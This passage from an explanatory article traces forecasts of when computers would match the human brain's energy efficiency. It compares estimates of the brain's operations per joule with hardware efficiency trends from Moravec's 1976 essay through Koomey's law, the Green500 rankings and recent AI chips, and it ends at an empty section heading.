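# Forecasts of when computers would match the brain's energy efficiency, and how they fared

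## What it means for a computer to match the brain's efficiency

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Since the 1970s, engineers and futurists have compared that figure with the power consumption of computers to estimate when machines would do as much computing per unit of energy as the brain. Some named a year, while others published an estimate of the brain's computing and a hardware trend from which a year can be calculated. The forecasts range from a 1976 calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec to the roadmaps of chip and supercomputer makers in the 2020s, and they disagree by decades. Much of the disagreement comes from differing estimates of how many operations per second the brain performs, which nobody has measured.

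### Energy, operations and precision

In these forecasts, a computer's efficiency is the number of operations, or computing steps, it performs per joule of energy. A device that draws one watt of power uses one joule every second, so operations per joule is the same as operations per second per watt. For example, a chip that performs 10¹² (a trillion) operations per second and draws 10 watts performs 10¹¹ operations per joule.

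Forecasters count different kinds of steps. Moravec counted instructions, the basic commands of a processor, in millions per second (MIPS). Most recent writers count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in scientific notation. Writers on the brain often count synaptic operations instead. A synaptic operation is the processing of one signal at a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another.

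The energy a FLOP uses also depends on its precision, the number of bits that a computer uses to store each number. Precision ranges from 64 bits in scientific computing down to 4 in recent AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, explains in the notes to its chip data that more bits require more storage and computing. Sharma (2026) estimates in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that halving the precision multiplies the operations per joule by two to four.

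A computer's efficiency figure also depends on whether it comes from a specification sheet or a power meter. Peak efficiency is the manufacturer's stated maximum rate divided by the rated power, while measured efficiency is the rate a machine achieves on a benchmark divided by the power it draws. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives NVIDIA's H100 chip a peak of 1.4×10¹² FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic. In June 2026 the most efficient supercomputer in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a French system called KAIROS with NVIDIA chips of the same generation, achieved 7.3×10¹⁰ FLOP per joule in a 64-bit benchmark, about a nineteenth of the H100's peak.

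### The brain's power budget

Physiologists calculate the brain's power from the oxygen it consumes. The classic method, which *Where Is the Oxygen?* describes, multiplies the rate of blood flow by the difference in oxygen content between the blood entering the brain and the blood leaving it. Using this method, the physiologist Seymour Kety estimated that the brain consumes about 50 millilitres of oxygen a minute, a fifth of what the whole body uses at rest. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so Kety's figure is equivalent to roughly 17 watts. Nutritional estimates are similar. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, for example, converts 400 kilocalories a day to about 20 watts.

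Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, estimate that goal-directed thought raises the brain's energy use only 5% above its resting level. A forecaster can therefore treat the brain's wattage as a constant.

People disagree about how much of the brain's energy use to count as computing. Jamadar and colleagues attribute to signalling about 70% of the energy used in the grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses, but 18% of the energy used in the white matter, the long-distance wiring. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle started from 25 watts and rounded down to 10 to exclude energy that does no useful computing. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) separates the two uses, and counting only computation would make the brain look far more efficient than it does at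 20 watts. But a computer also uses energy to move data between its parts, so it is fairer to count all the energy that each uses.

Forecasters have used values from 10 to 40 watts. That fourfold range turns out to be one of the smaller uncertainties.

### Speed, price and power

A claim that a computer has matched the brain may mean that it is as fast as the brain, as fast at an affordable price, or as fast while using the same amount of power. Only a forecast of the third kind is about energy efficiency, but writers often switch from one meaning to another.

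Speed alone is the easiest to match, because a builder can keep adding chips and power stations. The American supercomputer Frontier reached an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, using a million times the brain's power, according to IFLScience. If the brain performs fewer than 10¹⁸ operations per second, machines passed it in speed some time ago. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) treats more speed as achievable and better efficiency as the harder problem.

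The best-known forecasts by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were about price, specifically when a brain's worth of computing would become affordable. Computing prices can vary widely at any one time. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) listed a graphics chip with 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at about $10,000 and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 4×10¹⁷, at about $1 billion.

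Both kinds of claim can be converted into efficiency if the machine's wattage is known. Frontier performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on roughly 20 million watts, which is 5×10¹⁰ FLOP per joule. Or suppose a forecaster correctly predicts a $1,000 computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. If that computer draws 500 watts, it performs only 2×10¹² operations per joule, one twenty-fifth as many as a 20-watt brain of the same speed.

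Some sources estimate how much power a computer would need to match the brain. In *You're a Dim Bulb*, Zimmer (2006) reported a claim by the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen that the brain performs 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second on 10 watts, and that an equally powerful computer would need a gigawatt, or 10⁸ times as much power. Zimmer gives no date for when computers would close this gap.

Efficiency is the ratio of operations per second to watts, so a computer can match the brain's efficiency without matching its speed. A 2-watt chip that performs a tenth of the brain's operations per second is as efficient as a 20-watt brain. The computer also need not be able to do anything a brain can do. Carlsmith stresses that a computer with enough FLOP per second would still need memory, fast access to it, and software that may be very hard to create.

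Efficiency can also be compared by the energy used per finished piece of work instead of per operation. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, divides the brain's 20 watts by a median conversational rate of 200 words a minute, which gives 6 joules per word, and finds that language models on recent NVIDIA chips use less. The result depends on batching, in which a chip serves many users at once and so spreads the energy used to fetch the model from memory across them. The brain's figure also includes the energy it uses for seeing, hearing and running the body while talking. Almost all the forecasts in this history concern operations, and a machine can produce more words per joule than the brain while performing fewer operations per joule.

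### From a brain figure to a date

Every date for matching the brain's efficiency rests on the same calculation, whether or not the forecaster writes it out:

**parity date = start year + doubling time × log₂ [ brain figure ÷ (brain watts × hardware efficiency in the start year) ]**

The parity date is the year in which computers match the brain's energy efficiency. The brain figure is the forecaster's estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. Dividing it by the brain's power in watts gives the brain efficiency figure, in operations per joule. Hardware efficiency is the number of operations per joule that computers deliver in the start year, and the doubling time is how many years that number takes to double. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two efficiencies is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. An eightfold gap takes three doublings, and a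 thousandfold gap takes about ten.

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second is "more likely than not" enough to do the brain's tasks. At the brain's 20 watts, that is 5×10¹³ operations per joule. For hardware in 2025, we assume 10¹² operations per joule. Sharma uses the same value for 2026, well below manufacturers' peak figures, to allow for data movement, cooling and idle time. The brain is then 50 times more efficient, a gap of 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). If efficiency doubles every two years, computers would close the gap in a little over 11 years, in about 2036.

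Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Doublings needed | Parity date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 2036 |
| Brain at 40 watts | 4.6 | 2034 |
| Brain at 10 watts | 6.6 | 2038 |
| Doubling every three years | 5.6 | 2042 |
| Brain figure ten times higher | 9.0 | 2043 |

Disagreement about the brain's wattage moves the forecast date by at most four years. Each tenfold rise in the brain's estimated efficiency adds 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3), or between six and seven years if each doubling takes two years. A thousandfold rise adds about twenty years. A tenfold lower starting value for hardware has the same effect as a tenfold rise for the brain, so a forecaster who began from KAIROS's 64-bit measurement instead of 10¹² would need nearly four more doublings.

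Estimates of the doubling time differ. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years, and its *AI energy use* page still gives the same rate, roughly 40% a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a doubling time of three years for the graphics chips used in machine learning. The wider the gap between computers and the brain, the more a longer doubling time delays a match, because more doublings are needed.

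In a 2015 essay, which Sandberg (2016) quotes and criticizes in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated how long computers would take to match the brain's efficiency. He wrote that a computer with the capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, while the brain uses 10 watts. The gap is a factor of 10¹², or 40 doublings of efficiency. Assuming three years per doubling, he calculated that closing the gap would take 120 years, which puts parity around 2135.

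Sandberg objected that efficiency had doubled every 1.57 years, not every three. That change alone would bring Krauss's date forward to the late 2070s. Epoch AI's later figures are more favorable to Krauss on this point. The larger problem is that his forecast depends on a figure for the brain's operations per second that the quoted passage doesn't state. Sandberg recovered it by dividing the 10 terawatts by the average energy that computers then used per operation. The result was 4×10²⁰ operations per second, which is higher than most published estimates. Using the worked example's 10¹⁵ instead would remove nearly 19 of the 40 doublings. Sandberg said that the general practice of assuming a brain figure and calculating energy use from it "will give you any answer you want".

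### Where a brain figure comes from

A supercomputer's operators can measure its speed by timing a benchmark with a known number of operations. No such count exists for the brain, and it is not obvious what to count. The brain's signals are partly analogue, and Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, suggest that the brain's efficiency may stay unknown until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP. According to Sharma, counting only the signals that cross synapses gives a low number, and adding the processing in a nerve cell's branches, and then the slower chemical signals, raises it by orders of magnitude.

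Better instruments would help, though probably not enough. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and alter everything. The methods revealed interesting structure but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. Carlsmith therefore asks only how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, without claiming that the brain performs that many.

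Researchers have estimated how much computation the brain does in three main ways, and Merkle tried all of them in 1989. The most direct is to count synaptic events. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second. Such an estimate can be no more accurate than the firing rate it assumes. Olin-Ammentorp uses 0.7 impulses per second and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, which gives 3.5×10¹² to 3.5×10¹³ operations per joule at 20 watts.

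Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job engineers understand, usually the retina, work out how much computation a program would need to do the same job, and scale up to the whole brain. Merkle estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10¹⁰ simple additions per second and took the brain to be 100 to 10,000 times larger, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain.

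The last route divides the power available for signalling by the energy used per event. In an insulated nerve fibre, the impulse jumps about a millimetre at a time between gaps in the insulation, and Merkle calculated that each jump uses 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules. Ten usable watts would therefore allow at most 2×10¹⁵ jumps per second. He estimated that a signal crosses about one synapse per millimetre, so the limit on synaptic operations is about the same. The resulting efficiency figure depends on the energy per jump and the share of the brain's power that goes to signalling. It hardly depends on the brain's total wattage, because a brain that used more power could make proportionally more jumps. Dividing Merkle's limit by the brain's full 25 watts gives 8×10¹³ operations per joule, not far from the figure in the worked example.

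Merkle concluded that the brain's raw computing power is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. In the parity formula, using the high estimate instead of the low one adds ten doublings of hardware efficiency, or twenty years if efficiency doubles every two years.

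## How many operations per joule computers have delivered

Anyone with a power meter can check a computer's efficiency, but no single figure applies to all computers. In late 2026, the measured efficiency of the most efficient supercomputer and the specified efficiency of a leading AI chip differ by more than a hundredfold, mostly because they do different kinds of arithmetic.

### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford, and colleagues compiled the longest record in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard et al., 2011). They collected the speed and power use of computers from ENIAC, announced in 1946, to the PCs and servers of 2009, and calculated how many computations each could do per kilowatt-hour at full load. Most of the speeds came from a history of computing performance by the economist William Nordhaus.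 The efficiency trend includes only machines whose power use had been measured.

Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period. For PCs alone, they doubled every 1.52 years from 1975. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore’s Law* (2011) called the trend "Koomey's law", after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

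Sixty-three years at that rate is 40 doublings, a roughly trillionfold gain. In his 2015 essay, Krauss wrote that computers needed 40 more to match the brain's efficiency, and he thought it extremely unlikely that engineers could achieve them without essentially changing how computers compute. The first 40 did involve such changes, as engineers went from vacuum tubes to separate transistors and then to microprocessors. Between 1959 and 1961, when tube and transistor machines were on sale together, the best machine was about 100 times as efficient as the worst.

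The study's series shows how fast computers' energy efficiency improved, but its values can't be compared directly with a figure for the brain's efficiency, because a "computation" in the study isn't a FLOP.

For most of those decades, engineers shrank transistors to make chips cheaper and faster, and efficiency improved as a by-product because smaller transistors needed less energy to switch. The performance of PCs doubled about every 1.5 years, at almost exactly the same rate as their efficiency.

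Koomey (2010) reported that the trend line for all computers had an R² of 0.983, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The 2011 article described a doubling every year and a half as the long-term industry trend and confidently predicted that the improvements would continue.

But efficiency gains had already slowed. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey explains that the original study hadn't looked at the years after 2000 in detail. When he re-analysed the same data, he found that efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years in that period.

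The slowdown was easy to miss in the fit. Over nine years, the old rate would have brought a 53-fold gain, while the new rate brought an 11-fold one. That shortfall is a factor of five, on a chart that spans twelve powers of ten and where machines from the same recent year already differed by a factor of two or three.

Projecting from 2000, a doubling every 1.57 years would make computers almost 100,000 times more efficient by 2026, compared with about 1,000 times for a doubling every 2.6 years.

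### Why the improvement slowed

Each time a transistor switches on and off, it uses roughly C × V² of energy, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to change the voltage) and V is the supply voltage. Until about 2000, engineers who made a transistor smaller also lowered its voltage in proportion, a practice called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

If a new generation of transistors is 30% smaller in every dimension, its capacitance falls by 30%. If the voltage also falls by 30%, V² falls by about half, and the energy per switch drops to about a third (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls by only 30%.

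Voltages stopped falling because a transistor never switches off completely. An energy barrier holds electrons back, but heat always gives a few of them enough energy to cross, so some current leaks through. A chip that runs at a lower voltage needs a lower barrier to stay fast, and leakage grows exponentially as the barrier is lowered. At some point, lowering the voltage further wastes more energy through leakage than it saves in switching.

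The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that many possible replacements for today's transistors also work by regulating the flow of electrons over a thermodynamic barrier, and so will have power limits of their own. The report described circuits designed for one application or algorithm as more promising, an approach AI chips later took.

In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could in theory become 10¹¹ times more efficient. Koomey and colleagues calculated that they had improved by a factor of 4×10⁴ by 2009, which left them 21 doublings short of Feynman's limit.

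In a 2016 article in Electronic Design, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chip maker AMD noted that efficiency grows a hundredfold in ten years if it doubles every year and a half, but 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years. AMD's products from 2008 to 2016 followed the slower trend almost exactly. Servers in a standard benchmark did slightly worse, doubling in efficiency every 2.9 years.

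The same article reports faster progress in "typical-use" efficiency, which doubled every 1.7 years in AMD's notebook computers, close to the old rate. Most computers spend nearly all their time idle or asleep, and engineers had become good at cutting the power they use in those states. This extends battery life but doesn't reduce the energy each operation takes. The brain uses almost as much energy at rest as in hard thought, so a comparison with it should use efficiency at full load.

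### Supercomputers on a power meter

The best metered record since 2007 is the Green500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by their efficiency in 64-bit arithmetic. Wu Feng and Kirk Cameron of Virginia Tech founded it. According to eWeek's *Top 25 Most Energy Efficient Supercomputers*, Feng's interest began in 2001 at Los Alamos, where he was struggling to keep an overheating supercomputer running. He built a replacement that used only 3.2 kilowatts to run 240 slow processors.

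The benchmark is Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations. The early lists need some caution. According to Virginia Tech's *Inaugural Green500 List* (2007), measured power figures were available for just over 200 of the 500 machines. The team estimated power for the rest from their specifications and discouraged readers from comparing the two groups.

eWeek gives the first winner, an IBM Blue Gene machine in Britain, 357 million FLOP per joule. A year later, as Jackson (2008) reported in *IBM-Based Systems Top List of 'Greenest' Supercomputers*, a machine in Warsaw became the first leader above 500 million. One gigaflop per watt is 10⁹ FLOP per joule.

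| Green500 list | Most efficient machine | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Blue Gene/P, Daresbury, UK | 0.36 |
| November 2008 | IBM BladeCenter QS22, Warsaw | 0.54 |
| November 2012 | Beacon, Tennessee | 2.50 |
| November 2014 | L-CSC, Darmstadt | 5.27 |
| June 2022 | Frontier test system, Oak Ridge | 62.68 |
| November 2022 | Henri, Flatiron Institute, US | 65.09 |
| November 2025 | KAIROS, Toulouse | 73.28 |
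| June 2026 | KAIROS, Toulouse | 73.28 |
| November 2026 | KAIROS, Toulouse | 73.28 |

KAIROS became the most energy-efficient supercomputer in November 2025, according to TOP500 (2025), and still ranked first a year later. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that none of the ten most efficient machines changed position between June and November 2026.

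Efficiency rose 205-fold in the 18 years from the first leader to KAIROS, doubling every 2.3 years on average. Studies of the wider list found similar rates. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the maximum efficiency of machines from 2008 to 2023 doubled every 2.29 years. Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* found a doubling every 2.1 years from 2009 to 2019 for the fastest machine, the top tenth and the whole list. It starts in 2009 because Koomey considers earlier data unreliable.

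But nearly all of the gain came before mid-2022. The table shows a rise of only 17% in the almost four and a half years since. At that pace, efficiency would take about twenty years to double.

One reason is that few people are building new supercomputers. TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new machines in the November 2026 list, by far the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up memory and other components, and denies that the technology has slowed. That denial is probably right for AI chips in general, but progress in 64-bit arithmetic does seem to have slowed, because chip makers now put much of their effort into lower-precision arithmetic, which doesn't improve Linpack scores.

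The leading scores also slightly overstate the efficiency of large machines, because some come from small systems. The test system that led in June 2022 was basically one rack of Frontier (TOP500, 2022), and KAIROS draws only 46 kilowatts. JUPITER Booster in Germany, which has the same NVIDIA chips as KAIROS, performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second on 15.8 megawatts, or 63 gigaflops per watt, which is 14% below KAIROS. Its power draw is still well within the 20-megawatt target that planners once set for a machine of that speed.

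Dividing KAIROS's listed speed of 3.05 petaflops by its listed power gives 66 gigaflops per watt, not 73, probably because operators may submit a separate run tuned for efficiency. The difference is about a seventh of a doubling, which is too small to matter to a forecast.

### AI chips: dense and sparse rates

The record for AI chips comes mostly from makers' specifications, which often give two peak rates for the same chip. The dense rate counts every multiplication and addition in a matrix calculation. The sparse rate applies only if two of every four neighbouring weights in a neural network are zero. The chip then skips the zeros and finishes in half the time, but the maker still counts the skipped operations as performed.

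A sparse rate is normally twice the dense rate at the same power. To reach it, engineers have to prune a network to fit the sparsity pattern, and many don't. Most estimates of synaptic operations count only signals that reach a synapse, so it seems fairer to count only the operations a chip performs.

Sharma lists sparse peaks for recent NVIDIA chips. For the B200, from the Blackwell generation of 2024, the table gives 4×10¹² FLOP per joule at 16 bits, 2×10¹³ at 8 bits and 4×10¹³ at 4 bits. The 8-bit and 4-bit values look about twice too high, for three reasons:

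- Efficiency rises fivefold between 16 and 8 bits, although Sharma's own text puts the gain from halving precision at two to four.
- The B200 draws about a kilowatt, so the 4-bit value implies 40 petaflops. Sharma gives its successor, Rubin, only 50 petaflops on roughly twice the power.
- AMD's competing MI355X is far slower than that. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a machine with more than 4,000 of these chips and a 4-bit peak of 40 exaflops, which is at most 10 petaflops per chip.

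If the 16-bit value is right and each halving of precision doubles the rate, the B200's sparse peaks are 8×10¹² operations per joule at 8 bits and 1.6×10¹³ at 4 bits. The dense peaks are half as high.

This correction reverses the trend in the table's 4-bit inference values. Uncorrected, they fall from 4×10¹³ operations per joule for Blackwell to 2.5×10¹³ for Rubin. Sharma says that Rubin is not strictly more efficient per chip than Blackwell, because its power rose to between 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts. After the correction, Rubin is about 55% more efficient. Over two years that is roughly 25% a year, slower than the 40% a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading chips.

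Sandberg noted in 2016 that NVIDIA's Titan X performed 6.2×10¹² FLOP per second on 250 watts. The H100 value below is from Epoch AI. The B200 and Rubin values are half of Sharma's sparse rates, with the B200's 4-bit rate corrected as above.

| Chip | Precision | Dense peak, FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Titan X (in use by 2016) | 32 bits | 2.5×10¹⁰ |
| H100 (2022) | 16 bits | 1.4×10¹² |
| B200 (2024) | 16 bits | 2×10¹² |
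| B200 (2024) | 4 bits | 8×10¹² |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 bits | 1.3×10¹³ |

### How much of the gain came from lower precision

Peak efficiency rose 320-fold in about eight years between the Titan X and the B200 at 4 bits, doubling about once a year. This was faster than Koomey's law in its best decades, but the B200's 4-bit operations are much smaller than the Titan X's.

The effect of precision is clearest when the same machine is tested at both high and low precision. A benchmark called HPL-MxP solves linear equations as Linpack does, but does much of the arithmetic at lower precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. In the June 2026 results from TOP500, the American machine El Capitan was 9.6 times faster on this benchmark than on Linpack. If it drew about the same power on both, it delivered almost 6×10¹¹ FLOP per joule on HPL-MxP, compared with 6×10¹⁰ on Linpack. At the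 Green500's long-run pace of improvement, a gain that large would take more than seven years.

The size of the effect depends on the chip. China's LineShine, which has no AI accelerators, gained a factor of 3.6. A SoftBank machine with NVIDIA's B200 chips gained a factor of 24.4, while two machines with the previous generation of NVIDIA chips gained 7.9 and 16.4. This is some evidence that NVIDIA has been favouring low precision over the 64-bit arithmetic that the Green500 measures.

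The gap is even wider in peak rates. Lux can reach 0.317 exaflops at 64 bits, 20 at 8 bits and 40 at 4 bits. The same chips are 126 times faster at 4 bits than at 64, so each halving of the number of bits multiplies their speed by 3.4 on average.

These ratios can be used to divide the 320-fold gain between better hardware and lower precision. If better circuits and chip designs improved efficiency by 40% a year, Epoch AI's rate, they contributed a factor of 15 over eight years. That leaves a factor of about 22 for the move from 32 bits to 4, or 2.8 for each of the three halvings, which is within Sharma's range. Lower precision would then account for slightly more of the gain than better hardware. The split is approximate because some design changes, such as circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, only help with low-precision numbers.

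Gains from lowering numerical precision are running out, because 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1. A forecaster who expects the yearly doubling seen between the Titan X and the B200 to continue is assuming that engineers will find another source of gains.

### Why machines fall short of their peak

Even Linpack, which suits supercomputers well, doesn't keep all their circuits busy. In June 2026, JUPITER Booster achieved 82% of its theoretical peak, El Capitan 64%, and Aurora, another American machine, 51%.

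Most programs do worse, usually because the processor has to wait for data. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a benchmark that does little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. El Capitan performs 1.7×10¹⁶ FLOP per second on HPCG, which is 0.6% of its peak.

Memory speed also limits AI chips. Rubin can read about 22 terabytes, or 44 trillion 4-bit numbers, from memory per second. To reach its peak of 50 petaflops, it must perform over 1,100 operations for every number it reads. It can do this when multiplying large matrices, because it uses each number many times. Without batching, a language model performs far fewer operations per number.

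A chip's rated power leaves out the energy used by the other processors and the network, and the losses in power supplies. Sharma estimates that cooling and other overheads take between a fifth and a third of a data centre's electricity. For real AI work in 2026, Sharma uses a value of 10¹² FLOP per joule, which is half the B200's dense 16-bit peak. That seems reasonable for a busy, well-run system and optimistic for many others.

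### Three reference values for late 2026

The right value for judging a forecast depends on which operations it counted. A forecast about scientific supercomputers should be compared with the efficiency measured on 64-bit arithmetic, while one that counted simple synaptic events can reasonably be compared with the efficiency of 4-bit arithmetic. The table gives three values that cover this range, and its last column shows how many operations per second a machine with each efficiency would perform on the brain's 20 watts.

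| Reference value | FLOP per joule | FLOP per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Measured 64-bit efficiency of a whole machine (KAIROS) | 7.3×10¹⁰ | 1.5×10¹² |
| Dense 16-bit peak of a leading chip (B200) | 2×10¹² | 4×10¹³ |
| Dense 4-bit peak of a leading chip (Blackwell and Rubin) | 10¹³ | 2×10¹⁴ |

The first value is the most certain. The 16-bit value depends on Sharma's rounded figure for the B200, but it is plausible given the older H100's 1.4×10¹². The 4-bit value, a round number between the estimates for the B200 and Rubin, is the least certain. Sharma also lists 1.8×10¹³ for training on Rubin and labels it a sparse rate, although developers rarely train networks with sparsity. If that rate is dense, the 4-bit value of 10¹³ is too low for Rubin by a factor of almost two.

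Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons and synapses, don't fit in this table because their makers count synaptic operations instead of FLOPs.

The highest reference value is 137 times the lowest, or about seven doublings. If efficiency doubles every two years, using one instead of the other shifts the date when computers match the brain's efficiency by about 14 years.

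## The first energy comparisons, 1976 to 1989

In 1976 Hans Moravec was at Stanford, trying to program a vehicle to steer around obstacles using a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he blamed the hardware. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), revised as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he argued that AI researchers were using computers about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system. A few paragraphs of the essay compare the brain's energy efficiency with that of computers and their parts.

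### Moravec's measure of computing

Moravec wanted a unit that would apply equally to neurons and transistors. He reasoned that a thing that computes changes state in complicated and unexpected ways, while a rock just sits there. If a system can move to any of N equally likely next states, and each move takes t seconds, then:

**compute power = log₂ N ÷ t**

The result is in bits per second. For example, a switch that can be either on or off after each millisecond has two possible next states, which gives one bit per millisecond (log₂ 2 = 1), or 1,000 bits per second.

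Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change every millisecond. The number of possible next states is 2 to the power of 40 billion, so its base-2 logarithm is 40 billion bits. Dividing by a millisecond gives 4×10¹³ bits per second.

His computer was the KA-10, a model of the PDP-10 that most AI laboratories used. In about a microsecond it could execute any of 32 instructions on any of 16 registers and any of 262,144 memory locations. That is 2²⁷ combinations, or 27 bits per microsecond. He reduced the total from 27 million bits per second to 8.5 million because many instructions give the same result in any order. The brain's compute power is 4.7 million times as high, which he described as "about a million". He separately estimated from the retina that human vision alone would take 100,000 to 1.6 million KA-10s.

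### Neurons and logic gates

Moravec used a limit from physics to compare efficiencies. Heat makes every circuit noisy, so a signal needs some minimum energy to stand out. For one bit, the minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, near room temperature, it is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules.

At that minimum, 4×10¹³ bits per second would take 1.15×10⁻⁷ watts. Moravec put the brain's power at 40 watts, so its efficiency is 2.9×10⁻⁹ of the physical maximum. He did the same calculation for the KA-10, which drew 10 kilowatts, and for three kinds of logic gate, the small circuits that make up processors. TTL was the standard kind, and integrated injection logic was a newer design that used much less power. The third kind used Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that work at about 4 kelvin and at the time existed only in laboratories.

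| Device | Share of the physical limit, as Moravec printed it | Recalculated | Bits per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 10⁻⁸ | 2.9×10⁻⁹ | 10¹² |
| KA-10 computer | 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.4×10⁻¹⁸ | 850 |
| TTL gate | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9×10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |
| Injection logic gate | "on a par with neurons" | 2.9×10⁻⁸ | 10¹³ |
| Josephson gate | 7×10⁻⁵ | 3.8×10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁸, or 10¹⁶ with its refrigerator |

Moravec rounded the brain's value up and the TTL gate's value down, so he concluded that the gate was a hundred times less efficient than a neuron, when the gap is actually tenfold. The last column shows the same tenfold gap without using the physical limit, which cancels out when both devices work at the same temperature. The brain produces 4×10¹³ bits per second on 40 watts, or 10¹² per joule, while a TTL gate changes state 10⁸ times per second on a thousandth of a watt, or 10¹¹ per joule.

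The error began in the 1976 version, where he left out the factor ln 2 and so made the minimum too large. The brain's share then came to 4.1×10⁻⁹, which he could reasonably round to 10⁻⁸, but he should have rounded the gate's 4.1×10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹. In 1978 he corrected the minimum but kept both rounded values. For the Josephson gate, he seems to have divided by the correction instead of multiplying by it, which made the gate look twice as efficient as it was.

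Correcting the rounding strengthens his case. He took injection logic to be 100 times as efficient as TTL, which makes it ten times as efficient as a neuron rather than equal to one.

Moravec concluded that engineers could probably match the human nervous system with known kinds of gate, if they found the right way to connect them. He proposed a million injection logic gates, or 10,000 Josephson gates, with a trillion bits of slower storage, and thought the result would use no more power than a brain. By his figures, this holds for the gates alone, since a million injection logic gates that each changed state every 25 nanoseconds would have the brain's compute power and use about 4 watts.

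### From efficient gates to an efficient computer

The KA-10 was far less efficient than the gates in the table, delivering 850 bits per joule, about a hundred-millionth of what a TTL gate could do. Moravec's own numbers account for the gap.

He supposed that the processor contained 100,000 devices, each able to change state in 100 nanoseconds. If engineers could rewire the devices for every new task so that all of them worked all the time, their compute power would be 10¹² bits per second. Under program control, the machine reached 8.5 million bits per second, almost 120,000 times less. A general-purpose computer of that era fetched one instruction at a time and applied it to one memory location, while nearly everything else in the machine was idle.

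The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from the parts. Each device in the KA-10 used a tenth of a watt, 100 times as much as a TTL gate, and was ten times slower. Moravec thought a careful designer could already build an equivalent machine that ran on 10 watts, which would make up the full factor of 1,000. Even that machine would deliver less than a millionth as many bits per joule as the brain.

Moravec's comparison favored the brain. He counted every state its neurons could reach under any possible wiring, but only what the KA-10 could do under any possible program. He acknowledged this unequal treatment, and wrote that his calculations might prove too pessimistic if custom chips became cheap to design and make. By the same calculation, if both can be rewired, the brain has 40 times the KA-10's compute power.

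He also rated neurons at their maximum speed. The 1976 version includes a more general formula for states that aren't equally likely. For a neuron that fires 0.7 times a second, the rate Olin-Ammentorp uses, that formula gives about 8 bits per second instead of 1,000. The brain would then deliver 8×10⁹ bits per joule, and the TTL gate would already have been more efficient in 1976. I doubt anyone would accept that as a fair comparison, even though a gate in a working computer is also idle much of the time. The measure treats a neuron as a single switch and leaves out how it combines signals from thousands of synapses.

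A count of gates also leaves out the wires between them. Charging a wire takes energy, as switching a transistor does, and larger machines need longer wires. In his much later essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that connections tend to dominate energy use once devices are nearly as small as the wires. Moravec had designed a network to link a million processors, but said only that it would cost no more than the processors themselves. He gave no power figure for the trillion bits of storage.

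So even if Moravec's gates were as efficient as neurons, a computer made from them might not be as efficient as a brain. He thought people lacked the computing power to design a computer that efficient within the next few years. He expected them to reach human equivalence sooner with ordinary processors and programming languages, even though these waste much of the gates' capacity.

### The ten-year forecast

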